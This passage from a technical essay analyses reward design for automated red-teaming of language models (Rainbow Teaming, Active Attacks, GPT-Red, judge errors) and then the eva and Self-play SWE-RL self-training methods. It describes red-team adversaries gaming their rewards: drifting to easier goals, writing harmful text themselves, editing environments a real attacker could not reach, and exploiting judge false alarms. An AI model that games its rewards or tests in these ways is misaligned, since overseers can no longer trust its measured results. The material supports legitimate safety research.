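Here x is a prompt from the adversary, y is the target's reply, and H(x, y) is the judge's estimate of the probability that the reply is harmful. The KL term measures how far the adversary's writing has moved from that of a frozen language model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The frozen model, which papers often call the "reference policy", never answers the prompts, so it is not a reference agent in the sense of PAIRED.

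The best adversary under this objective writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

(its probability under the ordinary model) × exp(its average harm score / β).

If β is 0.1, a prompt that always succeeds gains a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, over one that never does. Suppose a string of gibberish always succeeds but is a million times less likely under the ordinary model than a readable prompt that never succeeds. The adversary would still write the gibberish about 45 times less often than the readable prompt. The penalty keeps prompts readable, but it doesn't measure whether the harm is real.

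The objective also gives the adversary little incentive to find new attacks once it has a few good ones. Many later papers try to fix this, for example by adding a reward for novelty. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) generate a list of attack goals, then train an adversary to pursue them. They define the task as finding attacks that are diverse and effective "as judged by" a model, so success still depends on that model's judgment.

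### Rainbow Teaming and Active Attacks

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, sort prompts into a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles, with room for one prompt in each of the 100 cells. The search repeats these steps:

1. Pick a stored prompt, and pick a cell for the new one, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category and style.
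3. Discard the result if it is too similar to the original.
4. Let the target answer the new prompt, and have a judge compare the reply with the reply to the prompt already in that cell.
5. Keep whichever prompt drew the more harmful reply.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the stored prompts drew replies from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B that GPT-4 classed as unsafe. For Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, the figure was 98%. Samvelyan and colleagues then trained the Llama 2 model to refuse 1,200 such prompts. Its failure rate on 300 other prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, but 39% of the prompts from a new search against the retrained model still drew unsafe replies.

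The paper's appendix states that its score for prompts "coincides with regret", because a high score implies that some other prompt would have led to a less harmful reply. This argument compares two test cases given to the same policy, whereas regret in PAIRED compares two policies on the same test case. The score can still coincide with regret, but only because the target could have refused the prompt.

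Active Attacks periodically trains the target to refuse the prompts collected so far and restarts the adversary from its original state. Old attacks then stop earning rewards, so the adversary has to find new ones. Yun and colleagues trained adversaries with and without this change, then tested each against targets trained to refuse the other's prompts. The adversary trained with the change succeeded 31.28% of the time, and the one trained without it succeeded 0.07% of the time. The change took about 6% more computation.

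PAIRED produces a curriculum similar to that of Active Attacks because regret falls to zero once the target masters a maze. If every case is passable, the success reward also falls to zero once the target masters a case, so Active Attacks can produce its curriculum without a reference agent.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning in 2026

The adversaries of 2026 mostly keep the success reward and use more computation, longer interactions and additional checks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI adversary that trains against many targets that are also learning. It mainly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a search result. The adversary can test drafts on the target before submitting a final attack. In scenarios from a 2025 competition, it found more working attacks than human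 red-teamers.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained adversaries to hold a conversation and adapt to each reply. Against GPT-4.1, their best adversary succeeded on 91% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, up from 60% before training. Attacks in new conversations with three models not used in training succeeded 82% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and test set, which suggests that different models share many weaknesses.

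*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trains its adversary without using the target's replies. The adversary earns a reward of 1 if a classifier labels its prompt unsafe. After training, the program tests which of ten attack styles works best on a given target. The paper also uses the word "regret", but it means the reward lost by not always choosing the best style. This measures the adversary's choices and doesn't measure whether the target could have done better.

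### Rewards without a real failure

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (November 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of false rewards. A team at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia trained an adversary against the safety filters of financial-services applications for 50 rounds, each with four goals and twelve attacks per goal. The scorer gave each attempt a number c from 0 to 1, where 1 meant the target had fully complied with its policy. The adversary received a reward of 1 − c, and an attempt counted as a break if c was below 0.25.

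In one task, the adversary had to write a text containing a particular personal detail, such as a given phone number, that a detector would miss. The adversary could also get past the detector by leaving out the number or changing a digit. This case is unsolvable because no detector can find a detail that isn't there, but it would still earn the full success reward unless something checked that the text contained the detail.

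The bank's system withholds the reward unless it finds the exact value in the text. This check can also reject valid attacks that disguise the value with unusual characters, so the study compared other ways of checking. The table shows the error rates on 800 queries about the adversary's texts. Jev is a commercial model built to make decisions instead of writing text.

| Checking method | Accepts a text without the value | Rejects a text with the value |
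|---|---|---|
| Earlier language-model check | 13.5% | 11.0% |
| Text recognition and matching | 5.0% | 19.0% |
| Opus 4.8, a general language model | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Jev | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The other problem was that a judge might credit the wrong failure, such as a reply that revealed a customer's contact details when the goal was to break an unrelated policy. The team searched Opus 4.8's verdicts and found 274 credited breaks whose explanations suggested this mistake. One author reviewed all 274 and found that the target had not broken the intended policy in any of them. Jev rejected 223 (81%) of these false wins and accepted the other 51.

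The team chose the 274 cases because they looked suspicious, so the sample doesn't show how common such errors are. With only one reviewer, the team couldn't measure how often people would disagree. They also didn't test whether a better judge changes what the adversary learns.

The training formula suggests that even rare judge errors matter. It subtracts the average reward for the goal from each attack's reward, then divides by the standard deviation plus 0.1. If the judge wrongly gives one of twelve attacks a reward of 1 and the others get 0, that attack has a weight of about 2.4 in the update. If four attacks succeed, each has a weight of about 1.2, so an isolated false success affects the adversary's training more than one of several real successes. If the judge wrongly gives all twelve attacks the same score, the program skips the group.

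Comparing two judges doesn't show which is right. A small model named Laya, trained on verdicts by Opus 4.8, agreed with 92.3% of Opus 4.8's verdicts on new attacks, and Jev agreed with 80.3%. But a model trained on a judge's verdicts can also learn the judge's mistakes, and the team did not test Laya on the 274 false wins.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that when attacks improve a prompt step by step, people did not rate the replies from later steps as more harmful. One of these attacks uses a judge's score to guide its search. On the replies this attack drew from Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge was slightly worse than chance at telling harmful from harmless.

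Training the target can make false wins a larger share of all wins. Suppose a judge flags every harmful reply and 2% of harmless ones. If half of the target's replies are harmful, about 2% of the flagged replies are false wins. If training reduces harmful replies to 1%, about two-thirds of the flagged replies are false wins. Active Attacks removes the reward for real failures by teaching the target to refuse, but a prompt still earns reward if the judge flags the refusal too. An adversary that keeps searching would increasingly find such prompts.

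An adversary can also earn false rewards by changing its task. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe adversaries that could drift towards easier goals, and others that wrote the harmful answer themselves instead of getting the target to write it. Wallace and colleagues warn that an adversary can cheat by editing parts of the target's surroundings that a real attacker could not reach.

### Repairs that work without a reference agent

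Developers have a specific repair for most of these problems.

| Problem | Repair | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable prompts | Penalty for moving away from ordinary language | Yun and colleagues |
| Drift towards an easier goal | Multiply the prompt's score by its faithfulness to the original goal | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
| Adversary writes the harmful answer itself | Set the prompt's score to zero if it contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
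| Changes that a real attacker could not make | Fix where the attack goes, check its format and length, and pay nothing if it is invalid | Wallace and colleagues |
| Credit for breaking the wrong policy | Veto breaks that the scorer attributes to an unrelated failure | *Reward Integrity* |
| Empty reply or unreadable verdict | Count it as full compliance, then leave it out of training | *Reward Integrity* |

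Multiplying scores matters because adding them would let an adversary make up for an irrelevant prompt with good writing. Bullwinkel and colleagues have GPT-4.1 rate each prompt from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to the goal (f), use of the assigned strategy (s) and coherence (h). The prompt's score is

f × (s + h) / 200.

A fluent prompt that no longer matches its goal might get f = 1, s = 9 and h = 9, for a score of 0.09. The plain average of the same ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1, would be 0.63. If f were 9 instead, the score would rise to 0.81.

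A similar formula scores the target's reply as a × (c + d) / 200, where a is relevance to the harmful goal, c is harmfulness and d is detail. An irrelevant reply scores almost nothing, but a relevant, detailed and completely harmless reply can get a = 10, c = 0 and d = 10, for a score of 0.5. Although that is well below the 0.9 at which the program ends a conversation as a success, it still rewards the adversary.

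*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses a looser test of faithfulness in its Self-RedTeam method. The adversary rewrites a given prompt and earns a bonus if a classifier puts the new version in the same class as the original, harmful or benign. This stops the adversary from turning a harmful request into an innocent one, but it would not stop it from replacing a request about one crime with a request about another that is easier to get answered.

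Scorers that follow a fixed rule avoid some of the judge's mistakes. When the bank's adversary tried to extract an application's confidential instructions, the scorer looked for runs of eight text units that also appeared in a collection of such instructions. This rule leaves little room for interpretation, but it works only when the failure has a recognisable form. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* covers less predictable goals by having a language model write a marking guide for each one. For goals kept out of training, it measures success with separate detectors.

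These repairs all check validity or improve the scorer, and none tests whether another model would have handled the same prompt better. Most still depend on a language model's judgement. An attribution veto, for example, fails if the scorer misidentifies the policy the reply broke. Bullwinkel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as both target and judge when training their adversaries, although they measured the final results with a different classifier.

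### Regret when the target can always refuse

Suppose the target scores 1 for an acceptable reply and 0 for a harmful one, and a refusal is always acceptable. The best possible score on every prompt is then 1, so there are no unsolvable prompts for regret to exclude. Exact regret therefore equals the success reward, as it does on any test case where a perfect score is achievable, and replacing one with the other would change nothing.

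These conditions also satisfy the premises of Theorem 1, because a single policy, such as one that refuses everything, passes every case. That policy has zero regret on every prompt but is useless as an assistant. Minimax regret over harmful prompts alone therefore guarantees safety without requiring the target to be helpful.

The two rewards differ if the judge makes mistakes. In the table, a score of 1 means the judge flags the reply as harmful, and estimated regret is the target's score minus the reference agent's. The last column shows what regret would be with an accurate judge. In the last two rows, both the target and the reference agent refuse properly.

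| Prompt type | Target flagged | Reference flagged | Success reward | Estimated regret | Regret with an accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target gives a harmful reply | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both models give a harmful reply | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge flags every reply, even a refusal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge misreads only the target's refusal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Estimated regret corrects the success reward's mistake on prompts where the judge flags every reply, but it also misses real failures that both models share. The same weak-reference problem arises in robot control and web pages, but the consequences are more serious here. If a chatbot will help with a crime, its developer needs to fix that even if a competitor's chatbot would help too.

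A fixed refusal would be a better reference agent than a second language model. The developer could give the judge the adversary's prompt with a standard refusal, and subtract the resulting harm score from the target's. The adversary would then get no reward if the judge flags even the standard refusal, but would still get the full reward if the target gives a harmful reply that every other available model would also give. This would require one extra call to the judge instead of a second model. The method would not help when the judge misreads the particular wording of the target's refusal.

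Rainbow Teaming already has some protection against judges that flag every reply. Samvelyan and colleagues instruct their judge to compare two replies and ignore the prompts, so alarming words in a prompt should matter less. They chose comparisons over fixed-scale scores because such scores are easier to exploit and can't be used to rank prompts that have reached the maximum.

### How many failures would estimated regret discard?

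Samvelyan and colleagues tested the prompts found for each target on other models. They counted a prompt as successful if the classifier Llama Guard flagged any of four replies. The last column of the table uses their results to give a rough idea of the share of successes that would have zero estimated regret if GPT-4o were the reference agent. The share is a range because the published figures don't show exactly which prompts succeeded on both models.

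| Original target | Prompts that succeed on the target | Prompts that succeed on GPT-4o | Successes with zero estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 48% | 45–51% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 90% | 66% | 62–73% |
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 12% | 8–13% |
| Vicuna 7B | 93% | 41% | 37–44% |

Estimated regret would discard about two-thirds of the successful prompts for Llama 3 but only about a tenth for Mistral. The prompts in this experiment generally transferred better from safer models to less safe ones than the other way around. So estimated regret would discard the largest share of successes on targets that are hard to break, where each success is most valuable.

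Some of these shared successes may be false alarms that a regret term would correctly discard. In a separate test on cybersecurity prompts, an automated judge classed every prompt in the final grids as successful, while human experts agreed on 80% to 94% of them, depending on the target. The transfer experiment has no human labels to separate shared failures from shared false alarms.

### The judge has to treat both models alike

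Estimated regret compares two models, so it can be wrong even if the judge's average accuracy is good. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when it makes sense to compare attack success rates. It treats each rate as an estimate that depends on a threat model, which specifies the likely attacks, and on a definition of success. Computing a regret reward would require such a comparison for every prompt.

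Let h_T and h_R be the shares of harmful replies from the target and the reference agent. If the judge flags a share t of harmful replies and a share f of harmless ones, whichever model wrote them, then

expected estimated regret = (t − f) × (h_T − h_R).

If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, its mistakes shrink the estimated regret but don't, on average, create regret where the models behave equally well, because the false alarms cancel out. Unequal error rates can create false regret. If both models always refuse, but the judge wrongly flags 20% of the target's refusals and 5% of the reference agent's, the estimated regret is 0.15. An adversary trained on this reward would look for prompts that widen this gap.

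A judge can be more accurate on one model's replies than on another's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. These were difficult cases, and accuracy alone doesn't show how many errors were false alarms. But the difference is reason enough to have people check both models' replies to a sample of high-regret prompts before training on a regret reward.

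### When helpfulness counts

Refusing everything no longer works if the target also has to be useful. In one test by Samvelyan and colleagues, a system prompt that emphasised safety reduced the attack success rate on Llama 2-chat 7B from 92% to 51%, as judged by GPT-4. It also made the model refuse some harmless questions that looked unsafe. A red-team score that counts only harmful replies would improve without reflecting those refusals.

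Developers therefore add ordinary tasks to the target's training. Bullwinkel and colleagues fill half of each training batch with harmless requests and reward relevant, detailed answers to them. After training, their best-defended target complied with 4.7% of HarmBench attacks, down from 18.8%. It still answered 93.6% of a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, down from 95.6%.

Here the adversary still earns its reward only on harmful requests, so the target can still respond perfectly by refusing. Self-RedTeam also rewards the adversary when the target refuses a harmless request. The target may still be able to score perfectly on every prompt by answering the harmless ones and refusing the rest, in which case regret still equals the success reward.

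The two rewards remain equal even when the target can't distinguish between two cases, for example when a locksmith and a burglar send the same question about a lock and only the scorer has information about who is asking. As with the two repositories that have the same visible text, neither reward would give the adversary a reason to avoid the question. Refusing half the time would leave a regret of 0.5 in both cases, while a careful partial answer that scored 0.7 in both would reduce it to 0.3.

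The success and regret rewards differ when no reply can get the maximum score. This might happen, for example, when a scorer combines safety and helpfulness into one number and a request has both legitimate and dangerous parts.

| Request | Best possible score | Target's score | Success reward | Exact regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a partial answer is safe | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A full answer is safe | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

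Of two requests, the success reward favours the one on which the target is already close to its best, while regret favours the one where it has more room to improve. To measure regret here, the developer would need a model that gives good partial answers as the reference agent, because a stock refusal would score badly on both requests.

Prompt injection raises a similar issue, because the target should ignore the hidden instruction and still finish its original task. If an attack could delete a file that the task requires, no target could finish, and an adversary rewarded for every unfinished task would soon learn to delete such files. Wallace and colleagues instead reward their adversary for achieving its assigned goal, such as getting the target to reveal simulated private data, so it has little reason to make the task impossible. They also limit it to a single tool response or a small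 set of files that the task doesn't depend on, which leaves it few ways to do so.

### No published test

No published work appears to have tested a red-team adversary rewarded for the gap between a target and a reference model on the same harmful prompt. The closest example is a version of Rainbow Teaming that writes trivia questions. Samvelyan and colleagues have a judge compare the answers of the target, Llama 2-chat 7B, with those of the larger Llama 2-chat 70B, which they call the Oracle. The goal is to find questions that the smaller model gets wrong.

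A second, larger model helps establish what the smaller one should have written in response to a trivia question, since refusing to answer is not a correct answer and some questions have no correct answer. A question that neither model can answer will still be hard to score. Researchers have also used regret to choose ordinary training prompts, where the target also has to give a good answer instead of just avoiding a bad one.

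Researchers could test this directly for harmful prompts by training three copies of the same adversary against the same target. The first would receive the success reward, the second that reward minus the score of a stock refusal, and the third that reward minus a second model's score. People would then label a random sample of each adversary's successes without knowing which reward produced them. If the analysis above is right, subtracting the stock refusal's score should remove some false alarms while losing almost no real failures, but subtracting the second model's score should lose many of the failures that model shares with the target.

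## Writing training prompts by regret: the eva method

Chatbots also learn from ordinary requests, such as explaining a proof or planning a trip, where a refusal is a poor answer. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues used regret to write new requests of this kind in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024). They called the method eva and revised their account of it in *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025).

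The eva method extends preference training, in which a language model writes several replies to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The reward model is a separate network that predicts which replies people would prefer. Developers normally use a fixed list of prompts, and the model learns little from them once it handles them well. Eva changes the list as the model improves.

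### The objective and the score that replaces it

On paper, eva is a game between a creator, which writes prompts, and a solver, which is the target. Write r(x, y) for the reward of reply y to prompt x, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the creator draws prompts from π_φ, the target is π_θ and the best possible policy is π*, then

Regret(π_φ, π_θ) = E over x from π_φ of [ E over y from π* of r(x, y) − E over y from π_θ of r(x, y) ].

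The creator tries to maximise this quantity and the target tries to minimise it. Ye and colleagues expect the game to produce "challenging yet solvable prompts".

Nobody knows the best possible reply to most prompts, so the program samples N replies from the target and uses the best of them instead. The score of a prompt is

w(x) = max_i r(x, y_i) − (1/N) × Σ_i r(x, y_i).

This version is for online training, where the target learns from replies it has just written. For offline training, which uses replies collected beforehand, the program subtracts the lowest score instead of the average. Ye and colleagues chose each version because it worked well in their experiments.

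Suppose the reward model gives four replies scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The online score is the best minus the average, or 0.3, and the offline score is the best minus the worst, or 0.5. If the best possible reply would score 1.0 and the target's true average is 0.6, exact regret is 0.4. The online score is too low because none of the four replies was the best possible one. The offline score is too high because it subtracts the target's worst score instead of its average.

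One offline round has four steps:

1. The target writes six replies to each of 10,000 prompts, and the reward model scores them.
2. The program draws a quarter of the prompts at random, with probabilities proportional to w(x).
3. A language model rewrites each chosen prompt four times in succession, for example by adding a constraint, demanding more reasoning steps or moving the idea to a new topic.
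4. The target trains on a mixture of 80% rewritten and 20% original prompts.

The score therefore applies to the original prompts, while most of the training uses their rewritten versions. A high-scoring request for a cheap week in Rome could be rewritten with a budget too small for any hotel. Ye and colleagues describe an earlier method that edits mazes, estimates the regret of each edited maze and keeps only those with high estimates. The basic eva algorithm does not estimate regret for the rewritten prompts or filter them this way before training.

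### How eva differs from PAIRED

| | PAIRED | eva |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the cases | A network trained to maximise estimated regret | A language model with fixed instructions, working from high-scoring prompts |
| Standard of comparison | Best attempt by a separate reference agent | Best reply by the target itself |
| What the program subtracts | The target's average score | The target's average or lowest score |
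| Scorer | A program that detects whether the agent reached the goal | A learned reward model |
| Estimate for an impossible case | Always zero | Depends on the reward model |

Using the target as its own reference agent removes the need for a second network and leaves no separate agent to collude with. But, like the regret filters on random mazes, it tends to miss cases that the target rarely handles well. If the target writes an excellent reply to a prompt once in twenty attempts, a sample of six replies will include no excellent one about 74% of the time, and the prompt will then probably get a low score. Ye and colleagues expect the estimate to become more accurate as the target improves, which is plausible for prompts where the target does improve.

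The creator in eva also has no learned incentive to avoid bad prompts because its rewriting model, unlike PAIRED's adversary, receives no reward and doesn't change. Ye and colleagues did not train the creator directly on regret because they worried this would make training unstable. Selection still has some effect one round later, because the program scores the rewritten prompts before choosing which ones to rewrite again, but the target has already trained on them by then.

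Ye and colleagues state that, under mild assumptions, the target has the smallest worst-case regret at a local equilibrium of the game. This result applies to a creator that maximises exact regret, but eva's procedure only approximates such a creator.

### What a wide spread can mean

Ye and colleagues argue that prompts that are too hard or too easy get low scores, because their replies are all poor or all good. This holds if the reward model gives similar scores to replies of similar quality. In a maze, every failed attempt scores exactly zero, but a reward model usually gives six different replies six different scores, so nearly every prompt gets a score above zero, whether or not it has a good answer.

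The table uses invented scores to show how different kinds of prompt might rank.

| Prompt | Scores of four replies | Best minus average | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, and the target sometimes answers well | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Sound, but too hard for the target | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Unanswerable, and a confident invention scores highest | 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
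| Ambiguous, and one reading scores higher | 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Four equally good replies, but longer ones score higher | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

An unanswerable prompt may still be solvable in the sense used for mazes. If a user asks for the terms of a treaty that never existed, a good reply says that the treaty never existed. With an accurate reward model, a wide spread in scores means that the target sometimes notices the problem and sometimes invents an answer, so the prompt is worth training on. If the reward model gives an invented answer the highest score, as in the table, training on the prompt teaches the target to invent answers. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate reward signals could reinforce hallucinations and biases.

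Ambiguity also works differently here than in the two repositories with the same visible text, where the correct answer depended on hidden tests. A reward model scores only the prompt and the reply, so one policy can give the highest-scoring reply to every prompt, and no regret is irreducible. The target can always remove its regret on an ambiguous prompt by adopting the reading that scores highest. But the user may have meant something else, and a request for clarification might have been better than either reading.

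A consistent scoring error, such as extra credit for length, raises a prompt's priority until the target learns to exploit the error. The score gap then closes and the program selects other prompts, but the target keeps exploiting the error. As with red-team judges, this can happen without any intent to cheat, because the program selects the prompts where the scores differ most.

### Experiments with Gemma

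Ye and colleagues tested eva on Gemma-2-9B-it, a small Google model from 2024, using prompts from UltraFeedback, a mostly human-written collection. Their main benchmark was Arena-Hard, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's replies to 500 difficult prompts with those of an older GPT-4 model. Before this training, Gemma's win rate was 41.3%. One round of DPO, an offline method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies, raised it to 51.6%, and a second round, this time with eva, raised it to 60.1%. With RLOO, an online method, the win rate was 52.6% without eva and 62.4% with it, but the eva run used three times as many prompts in total.

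Some of these gains come from extra training. A second round of DPO on 10,000 new human prompts reached 59.8%, almost the same as eva, and RLOO with six times the original number of human prompts reached 62.7%. With three other offline methods, eva beat new human prompts by 1.2 to 6.1 percentage points. So eva's clearest practical benefit is that it can replace new human prompts, which are expensive to collect.

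The experiments also compared the regret stand-in with other ways of choosing which prompts to rewrite. Every row below except the first adds one round of training after the first round of DPO. AlpacaEval is another benchmark, and its win rate here is corrected for reply length.

| How the program chose prompts | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.6% | 55.0% |
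| At random | 57.5% | 53.4% |
| Highest variance of scores | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| Highest average score | 58.5% | 55.0% |
| Lowest average score | 56.7% | 55.0% |
| Smallest gap between best and worst | 52.3% | 53.8% |
| Largest gap between best and average | 60.0% | 56.0% |
| Largest gap between best and second best | 60.0% | 56.0% |
| Largest gap between best and worst | 60.1% | 55.4% |

The three gap-based scores did best on both benchmarks. But on Arena-Hard, rewriting randomly chosen prompts gave 5.9 of the 8.5 points gained, and choosing them by the gap added only 2.6. Choosing by the gap without rewriting reached 55.3%, so the two steps worked better together than either did alone.

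Choosing prompts with the lowest average score is the closest equivalent to the success reward, since it favours prompts the target handles badly. It did 3.4 points worse than choosing by the default gap and slightly worse than choosing at random. This is consistent with the argument for regret, but a low average from a reward model can also mean that replies to that type of prompt always score low, however good they are.

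The comparison doesn't test whether regret keeps generated prompts answerable. It covers a single round, in which the program chose among mostly human-written prompts, and every method then used the same rewriting instructions. Ye and colleagues offer a different explanation for the gap's success. DPO trains on the best and worst reply to each prompt, so a large gap gives it a clearer pair to learn from. That advantage would exist even if every prompt were answerable.

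Choosing prompts by variance reached a win rate of only 54.8%, which is hard to explain. The variance of any six numbers is between one-twelfth and one-quarter of the squared gap between the highest and the lowest, so choosing by variance and choosing by the gap should favour many of the same prompts. Variance puts more weight on the largest gaps, but that does not seem harmful in itself, because always taking the prompts with the largest gaps still reached 59.5%. Ye and colleagues report that the two measures were only weakly correlated, which would be surprising if they computed both from the same six replies. The difference in win rates may partly reflect variation between training runs, since they used only one random seed. A win rate near 60% on 500 prompts also has a standard error of about two points from the choice of prompts alone.

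Reply length complicates the results further. The average reply length on Arena-Hard rose from 651 to 733 during the eva round. On AlpacaEval, the win rate rose by 3.9 points without the length correction but by only 0.3 with it. Online training gave a larger gain in the length-corrected win rate, from 54.2% to 61.0%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell slightly from 24.6% to 24.3%, even though the rewritten prompts included more mathematics and coding problems than the originals.

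Ye and colleagues found that gains shrank over repeated rounds, with the score rising from 60.1% to 62.0% and then to 62.2%. Their possible explanations include prompts that have become too hard for the target to answer well and a reward model that is less reliable on unfamiliar prompts. They kept the reward model fixed throughout and suggest updating it alongside the target.

An independent comparison found a smaller advantage for eva. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) rebuilt eva for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, replacing the reward model with a language-model judge and a marking guide for each prompt. The rebuilt eva averaged 51.0 on three instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 50.5 for training on the original prompts and 50.2 for making prompts harder without considering the target's replies. Their own method averaged 52.0. It does nearly the opposite of eva,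 adding a constraint to a prompt only if two replies don't differ in quality, which avoids replacing prompts that already give a useful signal.

### Nobody counted the answerable prompts

Neither Ye and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues report what share of the rewritten prompts was answerable. Ye and colleagues had a Gemini model rate 10,000 prompts per round from 1 to 5. Average complexity rose from 2.90 for the original prompts to 3.98 after three rounds, and average quality from 3.18 to 3.73. The quality rating covered helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, but a prompt can score well on all of these and still contain contradictory requirements. The closest thing to a validity check is an instruction that new prompts be "solvable by humans", and no separate program or person checks whether the rewriting model complied.

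A related system, R-Zero, shows why such a count matters. In R-Zero, one language model writes reasoning questions for another, and a filter keeps questions on which 30% to 80% of the answers agree. Like eva's score, the filter favours questions that draw varied replies. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) found that the filter lowered the share of valid questions, and that only 27.64% of the retained questions were valid by the fifth round. The study also compared training on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, with training on a version in which another model had repaired those 507. The results indicated that invalid questions contributed to the decline in the answering model's performance. These findings show that a preference for varied replies can concentrate bad questions, but the 27.64% figure does not carry over to eva, which starts each round partly from original prompts and scores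 replies by quality instead of agreement.

A strong model can help estimate the share of broken tasks when a program can check the answers. *X-Coder* (2026) tried this on generated programming problems. For 3.07% of the problems, GPT-5-High's best solution passed fewer than 20% of the tests, which *X-Coder* treats as a sign that a problem may be ambiguous, unsolvable or wrongly tested. The figure was 13.12% for the weaker model R1-0528, so most of the problems it failed this way were probably just too hard for it.

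A program cannot check the answers to most of eva's prompts. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) notes that research on models that train on their own tasks has concentrated on areas such as programming and mathematics, where programs can verify results. For open-ended requests, people would need to label a random sample of each round's rewritten prompts, marking whether each one has no good answer or has one that the target failed to give.

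## A language model that writes bugs: Self-play SWE-RL

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-play SWE-RL, which trains one language model both to put bugs into real software projects and to repair them. The model therefore generates its own training tasks, and running the code shows whether a repair works. The injector, which writes the bugs, is the adversary, and the solver, which repairs them, is the target. Both roles use the same weights and differ only in their instructions.

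The system starts with a project's source code and the software needed to run it. The injector has to run commands and read files to find out which tests the project has and how to run them, because it isn't given this information. The solver can also run commands and read files.

### Five files and seven checks

The injector looks through the project, gets some of its tests to run, and then breaks something that those tests cover. It submits the result as five files:

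1. A script that runs the chosen tests.
2. A list of the test files. The system restores these files to their original versions before grading, so the solver cannot pass by editing them.
3. A parser, which is a short program that turns the test output into a list of passed and failed tests.
4. A patch, or set of line-by-line changes, that puts the bug into the code.
5. A second patch that deletes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal the bug.

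The second patch removes tests so that the bug resembles one that a project's tests missed. The solver is later given the reverse of this patch, which restores the tests, to show what the code should do.

The system then runs seven validity checks:

- The listed test files exist in the original project and include every test file that the second patch changes.
- The parser reliably reads the test output.
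- Enough tests pass on the original code.
- The bug patch changes a minimum number of code files.
- A minimum number of the passing tests fail once the bug is in place.
- Some of those failing tests pass after the second patch weakens them.
- Every changed code file contributes to the bug.

The last check tests each changed file separately. The system starts with the complete bug, restores only that file and runs the original tests. At least one failing test must now pass. This stops the injector from using irrelevant changes to reach the minimum number of files. It also rejects some genuine bugs, because if every failing test needs two files repaired at once, restoring either file alone makes no test pass.

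### What the solver sees

The system applies both patches and deletes the project's version history, which would otherwise reveal the original code. It then gives the solver the broken project and the reverse of the test-weakening patch, with a request to make the tests pass. The solver typically makes eight attempts at each bug, and an attempt succeeds only if all the tests pass.

The solver's failed attempt at a fix often leaves the code broken in a new way, which the system can use as another bug for the solver. Wei and colleagues call these higher-order bugs and consider them more like the mistakes developers make. They stop after one such step because longer chains would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

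The solver gets no written description of the problem. Wei and colleagues tried to have the model write bug reports, but the reports copied the tests, made little sense or converged on the same wording. Leaving out the reports avoids the mismatches between descriptions and tests seen in SWE-bench Verified, because the solver can read the tests.

The disadvantage is that the solver could write code that satisfies only those tests. Wei and colleagues did not observe this, but they suggest keeping some tests private in future versions. Private tests could again impose requirements that the solver cannot know about.

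### The injector's reward

The injector's reward depends on the checks and on the solve rate s, the share of the solver's attempts that repair the bug:

- −1 if any check fails
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

| Successes in eight attempts | Solve rate | Injector's reward | Success reward (1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.775 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
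| 8 | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |

Since 1 − 1.8s equals 1.8 × (1 − s) − 0.8, the injector's reward is the success reward on a different scale, except when the solver never repairs the bug. Such a bug would get the highest success reward, but here it gets the lowest reward of any valid bug.

The table might suggest that the injector should aim for exactly one success in eight. But it can only influence the probability p that each attempt succeeds, and the number of successes then varies by chance. If p is 0.05, all eight attempts fail about 66% of the time. Averaging over these chances gives an expected reward of

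R(p) = 1 − 1.8 × [p + (1 − p)^8].

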